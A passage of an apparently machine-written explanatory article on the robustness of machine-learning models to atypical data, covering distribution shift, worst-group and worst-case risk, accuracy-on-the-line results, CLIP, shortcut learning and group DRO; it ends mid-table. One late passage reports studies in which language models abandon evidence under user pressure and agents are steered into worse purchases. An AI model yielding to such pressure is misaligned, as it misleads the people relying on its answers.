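# Robustness of machine-learning models to atypical data, and the inspection tools that look for its absence

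## What robustness to atypical data means

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. Its developers collect inputs together with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers come close to the right ones. The model can then produce answers for inputs that nobody has labelled. Such models transcribe speech, read X-rays, sort email and drive cars. Most of the inputs they receive in daily use resemble the examples, but some do not, such as an X-ray from an unfamiliar machine, a caller on a bad line or a freeway lane full of traffic cones. A model is robust to atypical data if it performs about as well on such inputs as on the ones its developers expected.

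ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a technical report on the family of models behind most current AI, defines a robust system as one that performs equally well in all circumstances. No real system meets this definition, which is deliberately broad so that it also covers problems such as hardware failure. The report then gives a more workable description, in which robustness properties show how well a system performs on atypical data, as opposed to the data people expect in typical operations. An evaluator can apply this by measuring performance the same way on typical and atypical inputs and comparing the results.

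A model's performance on atypical data can matter a great deal. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways, calling the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". The cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Work zones make up a small share of freeway driving, but every freeway eventually has them.

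Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, in *A.I. Robustness*, analysed 560 papers and found the notion of robustness ill-defined across the field. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, note that computer-vision researchers alone have used it to mean anything from accuracy on a test set to resistance against deliberate attack. They want every claim to specify "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, divide the claim into four parts, and nobody can check it unless the developer specifies them all. The target is what should stay stable (here, the model's performance in use), and the modifier is what changes (here, the data). The other two parts are the range of changes and the tolerance, meaning how far the target may move.

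### Training data, test data and deployment data

Developers usually split their labelled examples at random into training, validation and test data, following the standard procedure that Freiesleben and Grote describe. They fit the model to the training data, use the validation data to choose between settings, and hold back the test data until the end, when they use them to estimate how often the model will err on new cases. Deployment data are whatever the model receives once it is in use, often with no person watching.

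Because the split is random, the test data come from the same pool as the training data, and a good test score is evidence about performance on more data from that pool. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a first-hand example of a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The startup had blood from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it asked university students to donate instead. A model could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, using differences in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking habits as well as disease. It would also have scored well on a random test set from those samples, but that score would have been a poor guide to its performance in a clinic where the healthy and the sick are both mostly older men.

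Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, picks the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) explain in *Machine Learning Robustness* that this approach assumes the training data and later data come independently from the same distribution, meaning the same overall pattern of which inputs occur and how often. When this assumption holds and the training set is large, average error in training is a fair estimate of average error in use. Ben Braiek and Khomh treat good performance under this assumption as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

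A model can do badly on rare cases even when the assumption holds. If one street photograph in a hundred shows a wheelchair user, mistakes on those photographs can add at most one percentage point to the error rate, so the training algorithm can reduce the overall error only slightly by correcting them.

### Inside and outside the domain of use

Whether an input is atypical depends on what the model is for. A model's domain of use is the described range of inputs and conditions that its developers intend it to handle. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft standard in the same series as the 2021 report, uses this domain to divide robustness into two kinds. It illustrates both with a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany.

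In-domain robustness is robustness to unusual conditions that can occur inside the domain. For the recogniser, these include distant background voices, a cheap microphone, a corrupted audio file and rare words. For example, German has absorbed many technical terms from English, which are now fully German but still atypical compared with the rest of the vocabulary.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness concerns inputs or conditions that typically occur outside the intended domain. The draft's example is Austrian German, which has its own words and pronunciations. By testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers, a buyer can learn what to expect when an Austrian calls, even though the recogniser is still not a product for Austria. The evaluator can choose one such neighbouring domain, add Swiss German as a second, or try to cover every form of German outside the intended domain.

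Data can be out of distribution as a collection even when every item in it is familiar. In an example from the draft, the intended speakers are half men and half women, but the recogniser is used in a workplace where 80% of the speakers are men. No single recording is unusual, but the measured performance can still change. If the recogniser gets 95% of words right for men and 85% for women (invented figures), its overall score rises from 90% to 93%. In a workplace with the opposite mix, it falls to 87%.

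The line between in-domain and OOD is partly a choice. Austrian German becomes in-domain when the company starts selling in Vienna, even though neither the model nor the speakers have changed. Terminology also varies. Ben Braiek and Khomh call unusual inputs from the same domain "shifted data" and reserve OOD for inputs from fundamentally different domains. The draft also counts adversarial examples as an in-domain matter. These are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, often only slightly, to make the model get them wrong.

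### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives later. Write x for an input, y for its right answer and P(x, y) for the probability that the two occur together. This probability splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Here P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the answer. Shifts are usually named according to which factor changes.

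In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. The cartoons look different from the photographs, but the correct label for a picture of a cat is still "cat".

In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Diseases cause symptoms, so a disease can become more or less common while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose that 80% of people with flu cough and 10% of everybody else does. In summer, when 5% of a doctor's patients have flu, a cough means flu about 30% of the time. In a winter epidemic, when 30% of patients have flu, a cough means flu about 77% of the time. A model trained in summer will miss cases in winter, even though people with and without flu cough at the same rates as before.

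In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. For example, the same soft drink is called "soda" in one US city and "pop" in another. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call this semantic shift and also apply the term to new categories, such as a fox shown to a model trained only on cats and dogs.

The type of shift affects how well a developer can correct for it. Under covariate shift, a developer can retrain the model after weighting each training example by its probability in the new data divided by its probability in the old data. Cases that have become more common then count for more. This method cannot help with inputs that never occurred in the old data, because calculating their weights would require dividing by zero. Severe concept shift usually requires new labels.

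No method is robust to every shift. The textbook chapter gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but all the labels swap, so that every cat is now by definition a dog. Without the new labels, nobody could tell that anything had changed. Any claim of robustness therefore depends on an assumption about which changes can occur.

### Three kinds of risk

After choosing the data, an evaluator still has to combine many errors into one number. Let f be the model and L(f(x), y) the loss, which measures how bad the answer f(x) is when the right answer is y. In the simplest version, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate, or one minus the accuracy.

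Average risk is the expected loss over the whole distribution:

$$R_{\text{average}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

This is the right quantity for measuring how often the model will be wrong over the ordinary mix of cases. Nobody knows P exactly, so ordinary training instead minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

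Worst-group risk begins with a list G of groups of cases, such as men and women, or day and night:

$$R_{\text{group}}(f) = \max_{g\in G}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

P_g is the distribution within group g. Worst-group risk measures how often the model errs on the group it handles worst, however rare that group is. An average can hide such a group. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco. A single figure for the three cities would have hidden the San Francisco result. Part of the difference between cities may come from the human drivers rather than the cars. A weakness of worst-group risk is that it leaves out any group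 missing from the list.

Worst-case risk applies to perturbations, specified changes to an input such as noise, a typing error or different lighting. Let U(x) be the set of permitted versions of the input x, including x itself:

$$R_{\text{perturbation}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in U(x)} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) describes robustness in terms of an adversary who may replace an input with any version from a permitted set. The model's robustness depends on how often it fails when the adversary always picks the worst version for it. Adversarial training, one method against shortcuts, is meant to reduce this failure rate.

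The worst-group formula takes the maximum after averaging, while the worst-case formula takes it before averaging, so they can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model classifies 100 photographs, each in a bright and a dim version, and gets ten bright versions and ten dim versions wrong, with no photograph wrong in both versions. Its error rate is 10% under either lighting, so its worst-group risk is 10% if the groups are "bright" and "dim". Its worst-case risk is 20%, because it gets one version of twenty photographs wrong.

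Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured something close to this in current language models. They wrote 136 families of elementary questions, each with one question and three close variants that changed, for example, the names or the layout of the picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Over four runs of each question, these models got all sixteen answers in a family right 85.8% of the time on average. A model with 97% accuracy whose errors were random would get all sixteen right about 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. These scores do not estimate failure in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in their trial panel had failed it at least once.

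### How large a drop is acceptable

The performance drop is performance on typical data minus performance on atypical data. In the 2025 draft, an evaluator sets a threshold before the test and calls the system robust if the drop stays below it. The threshold defines what "about as well" means, and the right choice depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote contrast a model that supports clinical decisions with one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. If the email filter's detection rate is five percentage points lower on unusual mail, its users delete a few more messages by hand. With the same drop, a model that looks for tumours misses fifty more of every thousand.

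The choice of performance measure matters as much as the score, because some mistakes are worse than others. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter can reject many harmless videos as long as it lets no harmful one through, whereas a shop may accept false alarms if the system catches most thieves. Both could lose five points of accuracy under bad conditions, and whether that is tolerable depends on which mistakes account for the loss. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness but, as Tamponi and colleagues point out, gives no figures.

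Limiting the drop in performance does not ensure that a model performs well. A model that scores 62% on typical data and 60% on atypical data drops only two points but may be useless on both. Some definitions therefore limit the level of performance instead. Ben Braiek and Khomh require that performance not fall below a permitted level, and *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) calls a system robust if its cost, such as a radar's positioning error, stays under a threshold for every value of the uncertain factor. A careful specification would limit both the level and the drop. Another measure, effective robustness, is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict.

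### Two models compared

Suppose a company has to choose between two models and knows how each performs on typical and on atypical cases.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on typical cases | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on atypical cases | 60% | 80% |
| Performance drop | 36 points | 14 points |
| Average accuracy if 5% of cases are atypical | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Average accuracy if 20% of cases are atypical | 88.8% | 91.2% |

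The averages weight the first two rows by each group's share of cases. With 5% atypical cases, model A scores 0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 60 = 94.2. Each extra percentage point of atypical cases lowers A's average by 0.36 points and B's by only 0.14, so the averages are equal when about 9% of cases (one in eleven) are atypical. Below that share, A is better by average risk, but B is better at any share by worst-group risk, with typical and atypical cases as the two groups.

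So a company that cares only about average performance has to know how common atypical cases will be in use, and it may not be able to learn this from its test data. A company that could not tolerate 60% on the atypical cases cannot use model A, however rare those cases are.

The figures in the second row are also harder to establish than those in the first. If 5% of cases are atypical, a random test set of 1,000 contains only about 50 of them. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p measured on n cases is 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.6 and n = 50, the margin is 0.136, so model A's true accuracy on atypical cases could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%. At the upper end, A would average about 91.5% even with a fifth of all cases atypical, slightly above B's measured 91.2%. Reducing the margin to three percentage points takes roughly 1,000 atypical cases.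 Collecting those by random sampling would require about 20,000 cases in all, which is one reason people who test for robustness often seek out unusual inputs or make them.

### Four views on how to get robustness

Researchers and engineers disagree about how to get a model like B, or better still one with A's score on typical cases and B's on the rest. Some think robustness follows from accuracy and broad training data, so developers should mainly collect more varied examples and build better models. Critics of ordinary training reply that it picks up shortcuts, features that predict the answer in the training data but not in general, such as the grass that predicts "cow" in Hornischer's *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (2026), and that training has to counteract them. Advocates of model inspection expect every model to fail in its own ways, and want engineers to test each one systematically,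 repair what they find and test again. The view closest to safety engineering and standards work is that a system needs a stated domain of use, thresholds that its developers set before testing and, where mathematically possible, a proof that the model stays within them.

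## The view that robustness comes with accuracy and broad training data

Some researchers see no need for special methods to make models robust. They expect a model that gets more of the ordinary cases right to get more of the unusual ones right too, because it uses the same knowledge for both. Broader training data help further by making fewer inputs unusual. If the developers of a German speech recogniser include recordings from Vienna, Austrian accents are no longer unusual to the model. A large and varied collection also includes examples of problems that no engineer thought to list, such as fog, cheap microphones and strange camera angles, whereas a method aimed at one weakness may help only with that weakness.

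The best-known evidence comes from image-recognition research from 2019 to 2022. The models from that period are now obsolete, but researchers tested thousands of them under controlled conditions, and later work on language models uses the same approach.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that was the main benchmark in image recognition for about a decade. Its standard version has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) suspected that years of tuning models against a single test set might have inflated the scores, so in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* they built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

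Recht and colleagues searched Flickr, as the original builders had, and kept to pictures from a similar period. Paid workers then looked at grids of 48 candidates and marked the ones that showed a given category. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who marked it became its selection frequency. The grids also contained pictures from the old test set, which let the team estimate selection frequencies for those too. The team then drew ten new pictures per category with matching frequencies, 10,000 in all, and removed mislabelled ones by hand.

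Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Yet the ranking hardly moved. The top model slipped to third, the fourth rose to first, and AlexNet stayed 64th. A straight line summarised the results well:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{original}} - 20.2$$

Each extra point of accuracy on the old pictures came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. If models had been heavily tuned to the old test set, recent models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had lowered every model's accuracy on the new pictures by the same amount, but they thought it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder. On the pictures that workers had picked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points above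 the original instead of 11.8 points below. Both sets of new pictures had correct labels and came from the same pool of candidates.

To illustrate how the ranking could survive, they proposed a simple model. Every picture has a difficulty τ, every classifier has a skill s, and the probability of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If difficulty in a test set is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

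$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers every score but does not change the classifiers' ranking by skill. The model assumes that any picture hard for one classifier is hard for all the others. Critics of ordinary training would dispute this, since a cow on a beach is especially hard for a classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows.

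Recht and colleagues repeated the exercise with CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories. The best model's accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while that of a model built with an older method fell by 12.5, from 85.6% to 73.1%. In percentage points, the better model was much more robust. But its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, whereas the older model's did not quite double. The better model's result is therefore less reassuring to anyone who cares about the number of mistakes relative to the number expected from the ordinary test.

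### The straight line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They distinguished synthetic shifts, which add noise, blur or artificial snow to existing pictures, from natural shifts, which use unaltered pictures from another source. ObjectNet is a natural-shift test set that shows objects against random backgrounds, at odd angles and from unusual viewpoints. It also differs from ImageNet in ways that have little to do with viewpoint. For example, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) points out that ObjectNet's photographs contain several objects, while ImageNet's often contain one.

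For models without special robustness training, accuracy on the ordinary test set closely predicted accuracy on the shifted sets. The r² of the straight-line fit, which is 1 when every point lies on the line, was 1.00 after rounding for the rebuilt ImageNet set and 0.95 for ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues fitted the line on a logit scale, which replaces each accuracy p with ln(p/(1 − p)) and so stretches the region near 100%, where a model has little room left to improve.

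Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the test to more than 3,000 models. They used the similar probit scale, Φ⁻¹(p), on which the step from 90% to 95% is almost three times as long as that from 50% to 55%. The fit reached an r² of 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years and 0.975 for a task of estimating an object's pose under changed lighting and textures. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by its most similar training examples, followed the same line as modern networks. Networks trained on anywhere from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures also followed it, so more data of the same kind moved a model up the line but not above it.

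The relationship between accuracy and robustness has exceptions, such as tumour slides from an unfamiliar hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship.

Miller and colleagues also described a simple setting in which a line has to appear. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

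$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})$$

The error of this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost always irrelevant to the classifier. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 80% ordinary accuracy falls to 72%, one with 95% to 88%, and one with 99% to 95%. The guarantee no longer holds if an adversary who knows the classifier chooses the direction. The theory thus supports the view for changes unrelated to a model's weak points, but not for deliberate attacks.

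### Effective robustness

If accuracy alone raises a model's score on shifted data, a high shifted score does not show that the model has any further robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore subtracted the part that the line predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

Here β is the line fitted to standard models, and ρ is the effective robustness of the model f, which is how far its accuracy on shifted data exceeds the line's prediction. Suppose the line predicts 60% on shifted data for a model with 75% ordinary accuracy. If the model scores 68%, its effective robustness is 8 percentage points. A model with higher ordinary accuracy might also score 68% on the shifted data, but if the line predicts that score, its effective robustness is zero.

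A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless, for example by lowering ordinary accuracy a lot and shifted accuracy a little. So Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the method.

Most of the special methods that Taori and colleagues tested added little on natural shifts. Only larger and more varied training sets helped on several of these shifts, and usually not by much. In the best case on the rebuilt ImageNet set, extra data reduced the performance drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One network trained on 300 million pictures had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, slightly worse than the line predicted. Taori and colleagues concluded that the problem would probably need new algorithms. In 2020, there was strong evidence that accuracy helps but rather little that broad data does.

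### CLIP and the search for its cause

This view became much stronger in 2021, when OpenAI presented CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text. It was trained to predict which of 32,768 text snippets belonged to a given picture. Users could then give it a list of category names and have it select the best match for a picture, so it could be tested on ImageNet without having trained on ImageNet's labelled examples. According to OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, this approach narrowed the gap between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data by up to 75%.

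OpenAI compared its best CLIP model with ResNet-101, a conventional network with the same ImageNet accuracy. The last column below shows a smaller CLIP model's scores from *Multi-Cache Enhanced Prototype Learning for Test-Time Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2025).

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-101 | Best CLIP | Smaller CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 66.7 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 64.3 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
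| Sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 | 46.1 |
| Renditions, such as paintings and sculptures | 37.7 | 88.9 | 74.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | not given |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 47.9 |

The ImageNet-A row exaggerates the difference, because that set contains only pictures that a model closely related to ResNet-101 had misclassified. The sketches and renditions are better evidence. Even the smaller CLIP model scores far higher than ResNet-101 on both, although it scores almost ten points lower on ImageNet itself. The larger CLIP model beats the smaller one on every set for which both have scores, so accuracy still helps among models from the same family.

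OpenAI then fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's internal features using ImageNet's training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost ten points, but average accuracy on seven shifted test sets did not improve. OpenAI compared such training to a student preparing for an exam by studying only past questions. The result counts against the claim that any gain in accuracy brings robustness, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that the gain has to come from broad training.

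CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to separate the effects of these differences. To test the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. The two models had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained language component raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

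They also ran the reverse test, with varied pictures and almost no language. They first trained a model on about 15 million Flickr photographs without captions. They then taught it categories using labels found by searching the captions for category names, which covered only about 11% of the pictures. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions.

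Prompts, the phrases around a category name such as "a photo of a", did not explain the result either. In more than a hundred experiments, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, much as mixing in random guesses would. Other models with CLIP's type of training objective showed little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet. Earlier experiments had shown that a larger sample from the same source does not lift a model above the line, so the remaining explanation was the choice of training pictures.

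Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to the diversity of those pictures. This is plausible, but they compared whole collections, which also differ in other ways, rather than varying diversity alone. The web also contains plenty of sketches and paintings, so these may not have been atypical for CLIP. CLIP scored 88% on handwritten digits, which OpenAI gives as an example of pictures its training data did not cover, while people scored 99.75%. Broad data seem to have helped mainly by showing the model more kinds of pictures during training.

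### Scale and data in 2025 and 2026

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, applied the same approach to language models. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved stages of training) to compare losses on general text with losses on tests of knowledge and common sense. For each type of model, the losses followed a smooth curve. Changing the training text shifted the curve substantially, while changing the model's size or even its basic architecture made little difference. Two models with the same training data and similar training loss should therefore do about equally well on the tests. This result matches Fang and colleagues' finding, though these tests were new tasks rather than unusual versions of familiar ones.

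Experiments that compare models by size give more mixed results. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that larger models are not inherently more robust. *EVALOOOP* (2025) ranked 96 models by how well they kept their programs correct over repeated rounds of rewriting, and 88 of them held a different place than in the ordinary accuracy ranking. Llama-3.1-405B came 28th, behind a model with less than a tenth of its parameters. But accuracy still predicted most of the order, since models moved 6.9 places on average, compared with about 32 if they had been shuffled at random.

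Social pressure produces less regular results. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested whether models keep to the evidence when a user insists on a different answer. When the user appealed to authority, Gemma models with 1 and 4 billion parameters got nothing right. The larger Phi-4 was right 44.3% of the time, but the even larger Qwen2.5-32B was right only 36% of the time.

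In *CAVEAT* (2026), agents shopped in an online environment that steered them away from the best purchase. At low reasoning effort, the three sizes of GPT-5.6 chose the best product in 0%, 11.7% and 51.7% of cases, and the largest reached 90.0% at high effort. All three sizes of the older GPT-5 scored 0%, so size helped only in the newer generation. In both experiments, somebody pushes the model towards a wrong answer, and Miller and colleagues' theory gives no guarantee under those conditions.

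Testing the view has also become harder. *LAION-C* (2025) notes that the older test sets contain pictures that are unusual relative to ImageNet, and *OODBench* (2026) adds that the boundary of the training distribution is unclear for models trained on web-scale data. A high score on sketches may now show only that sketches are common in the training data.

### What the view predicts

If the view is right, the next generation of models will fail less often on unusual inputs simply because it is more accurate and has learned from more varied data. The models that score highest on new tests of ordinary inputs should mostly score highest on unusual inputs too. Two models with the same training data and the same ordinary accuracy should do about equally well on unusual inputs, even if their architectures differ. A new model that did clearly better on ordinary tests but no better on unusual inputs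 would count against the view, unless its developers had tuned it to the ordinary tests.

The view does not predict that the gap will close quickly. By Recht and colleagues' linear fit, a model that scores 90% on the original ImageNet test would score about 80% on the rebuilt one, and a model would need about 99% on the original to reach 90% on the rebuilt one. These figures are extrapolations, because the best model that Recht and colleagues tested scored 83% on the original test. Faster progress would have to come from broader training data, which are easy to find for sketches but much harder for events that are rare everywhere.

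## The view that training must work against shortcuts

Critics of ordinary training see a more basic problem than the scarcity of rare examples, which is that average error depends on how often a model's answers are right and not on how it reaches them. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, detecting grass lowers the error almost as much as detecting cows. The critics conclude that developers must make robustness an explicit aim of training, by changing either the quantity it minimises or the examples it uses.

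### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to explain many failures that had seemed unrelated. In one, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, it could guess fairly well from the hospital alone.

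A toy experiment shows why an ordinary test cannot expose such a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) or going by position. All three also work on test pictures drawn at random from the same data. The network learned to go by position, and its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. A convolutional network, which detects the same patterns anywhere in a picture, could not have learned this shortcut, so a model's design can rule out some shortcuts before training starts.

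*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves mathematically that the standard training algorithm favours a shortcut in one simple setting, where the right answer depends on whether two features match.

Supporters of broad data can reply that a more varied collection would include stars in every corner. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that size alone would achieve this, because many shortcuts come from real regularities. Cows do spend more time on grass than on beaches, and a larger sample of the world would reflect that. CLIP's later results suggest that varied web data do weaken some shortcuts. But the data must include enough exceptions, and it is hard to know how many are enough.

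### The Waterbirds data

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset with a known shortcut, the background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes or oceans. A model must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or pelican, or a landbird. In the training set, about 95% of each kind appear on the matching background.

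| Training pictures | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Classifying the birds by background alone would give the correct label for 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 95%, but the wrong label for every picture in the two small groups.

Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it further on these pictures. With ordinary training, its average accuracy on new pictures was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. They weighted each group in the average by its share of the training data. If the worst group was the waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of those data, raising its accuracy from 60% to 100% would have added less than half a percentage point to the average.

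The network had classified every training picture correctly, including all 240 exceptions, so a developer who checked each group's training accuracy would have seen no problem. The network had presumably memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning to rely on the bird.

Waterbirds is artificial, but the same thing happened with real photographs in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task was to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst group.

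### Underspecification

In Waterbirds, the shortcut helps the model in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem. Several models may fit the data equally well while relying on different features, so which one a developer gets depends on chance.

They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. We can estimate this growth rate from early case counts, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.4 with D = 5 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. Yet the epidemic would peak with about 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and about 15% in the second. Fitting the early counts more carefully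 could not settle which forecast is right.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image recognition by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and other chance details of training. The models averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would differ by about half a point on ordinary pictures and about 11 points on pixelated ones. A model's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict how well it would do on pixelated ones compared with the other models.

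This counts against the prediction that two models with the same training data and similar ordinary accuracy will do about equally well on unusual inputs. More training data did not remove the problem, since a larger model pretrained on 300 million images still varied by 1.9 points on low-contrast images. Chance mattered much less for the natural shift in ObjectNet than for artificially damaged images, and the 50 smaller models varied by only 0.2 points on ObjectNet.

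Language models showed a similar spread. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to rate how similar two sentences are. All performed about equally well on the ordinary test. The researchers then measured how strongly each version associated professions with women or men, and compared this with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions depended on gender stereotypes much more than others.

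A developer who needs a particular behaviour therefore has to build it into training or test for it directly. Since many models are equally accurate on ordinary data, choosing one with the needed behaviour need not reduce that accuracy.

### Training on the worst group

One way to make robustness an explicit aim is to replace average error with worst-group error. Sagawa and colleagues call their method group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers and L_g(θ) for its average loss on the training examples in group g. The method solves

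$$\min_{\theta}\max_{g\in G} L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_{\theta}\max_{q}\sum_{g\in G} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

where the weights q_g cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The two forms are equal because the maximum is reached by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Switching all the weight from group to group could make training unstable, so the algorithm shifts it gradually:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h\in G} q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

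The step size η controls how fast the weights move. Suppose there are two groups with losses of 0.2 and 1.2, equal starting weights of 0.5 and a step size of 0.5. Updating both groups at once takes three steps:

1. Multiply each weight by its exponential factor. This gives 0.5 × e^0.1 = 0.553 for the easier group and 0.5 × e^0.6 = 0.911 for the harder one.
2. Divide both results by their sum, 1.464. The new weights are 0.38 and 0.62.
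3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss, so that the harder group now has more influence than the easier one.

If the losses stayed the same, the next update would make the weights 0.27 and 0.73. In practice the model improves on the harder group, so the weights move more slowly. The actual algorithm uses small random samples of the training data instead of computing each group's full loss at every step.

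The method has little effect if the network can memorise all the training data, because the training loss is then close to zero in every group and there is almost nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited memorisation, either with a strong penalty on large parameter values or by stopping training early.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (%) | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
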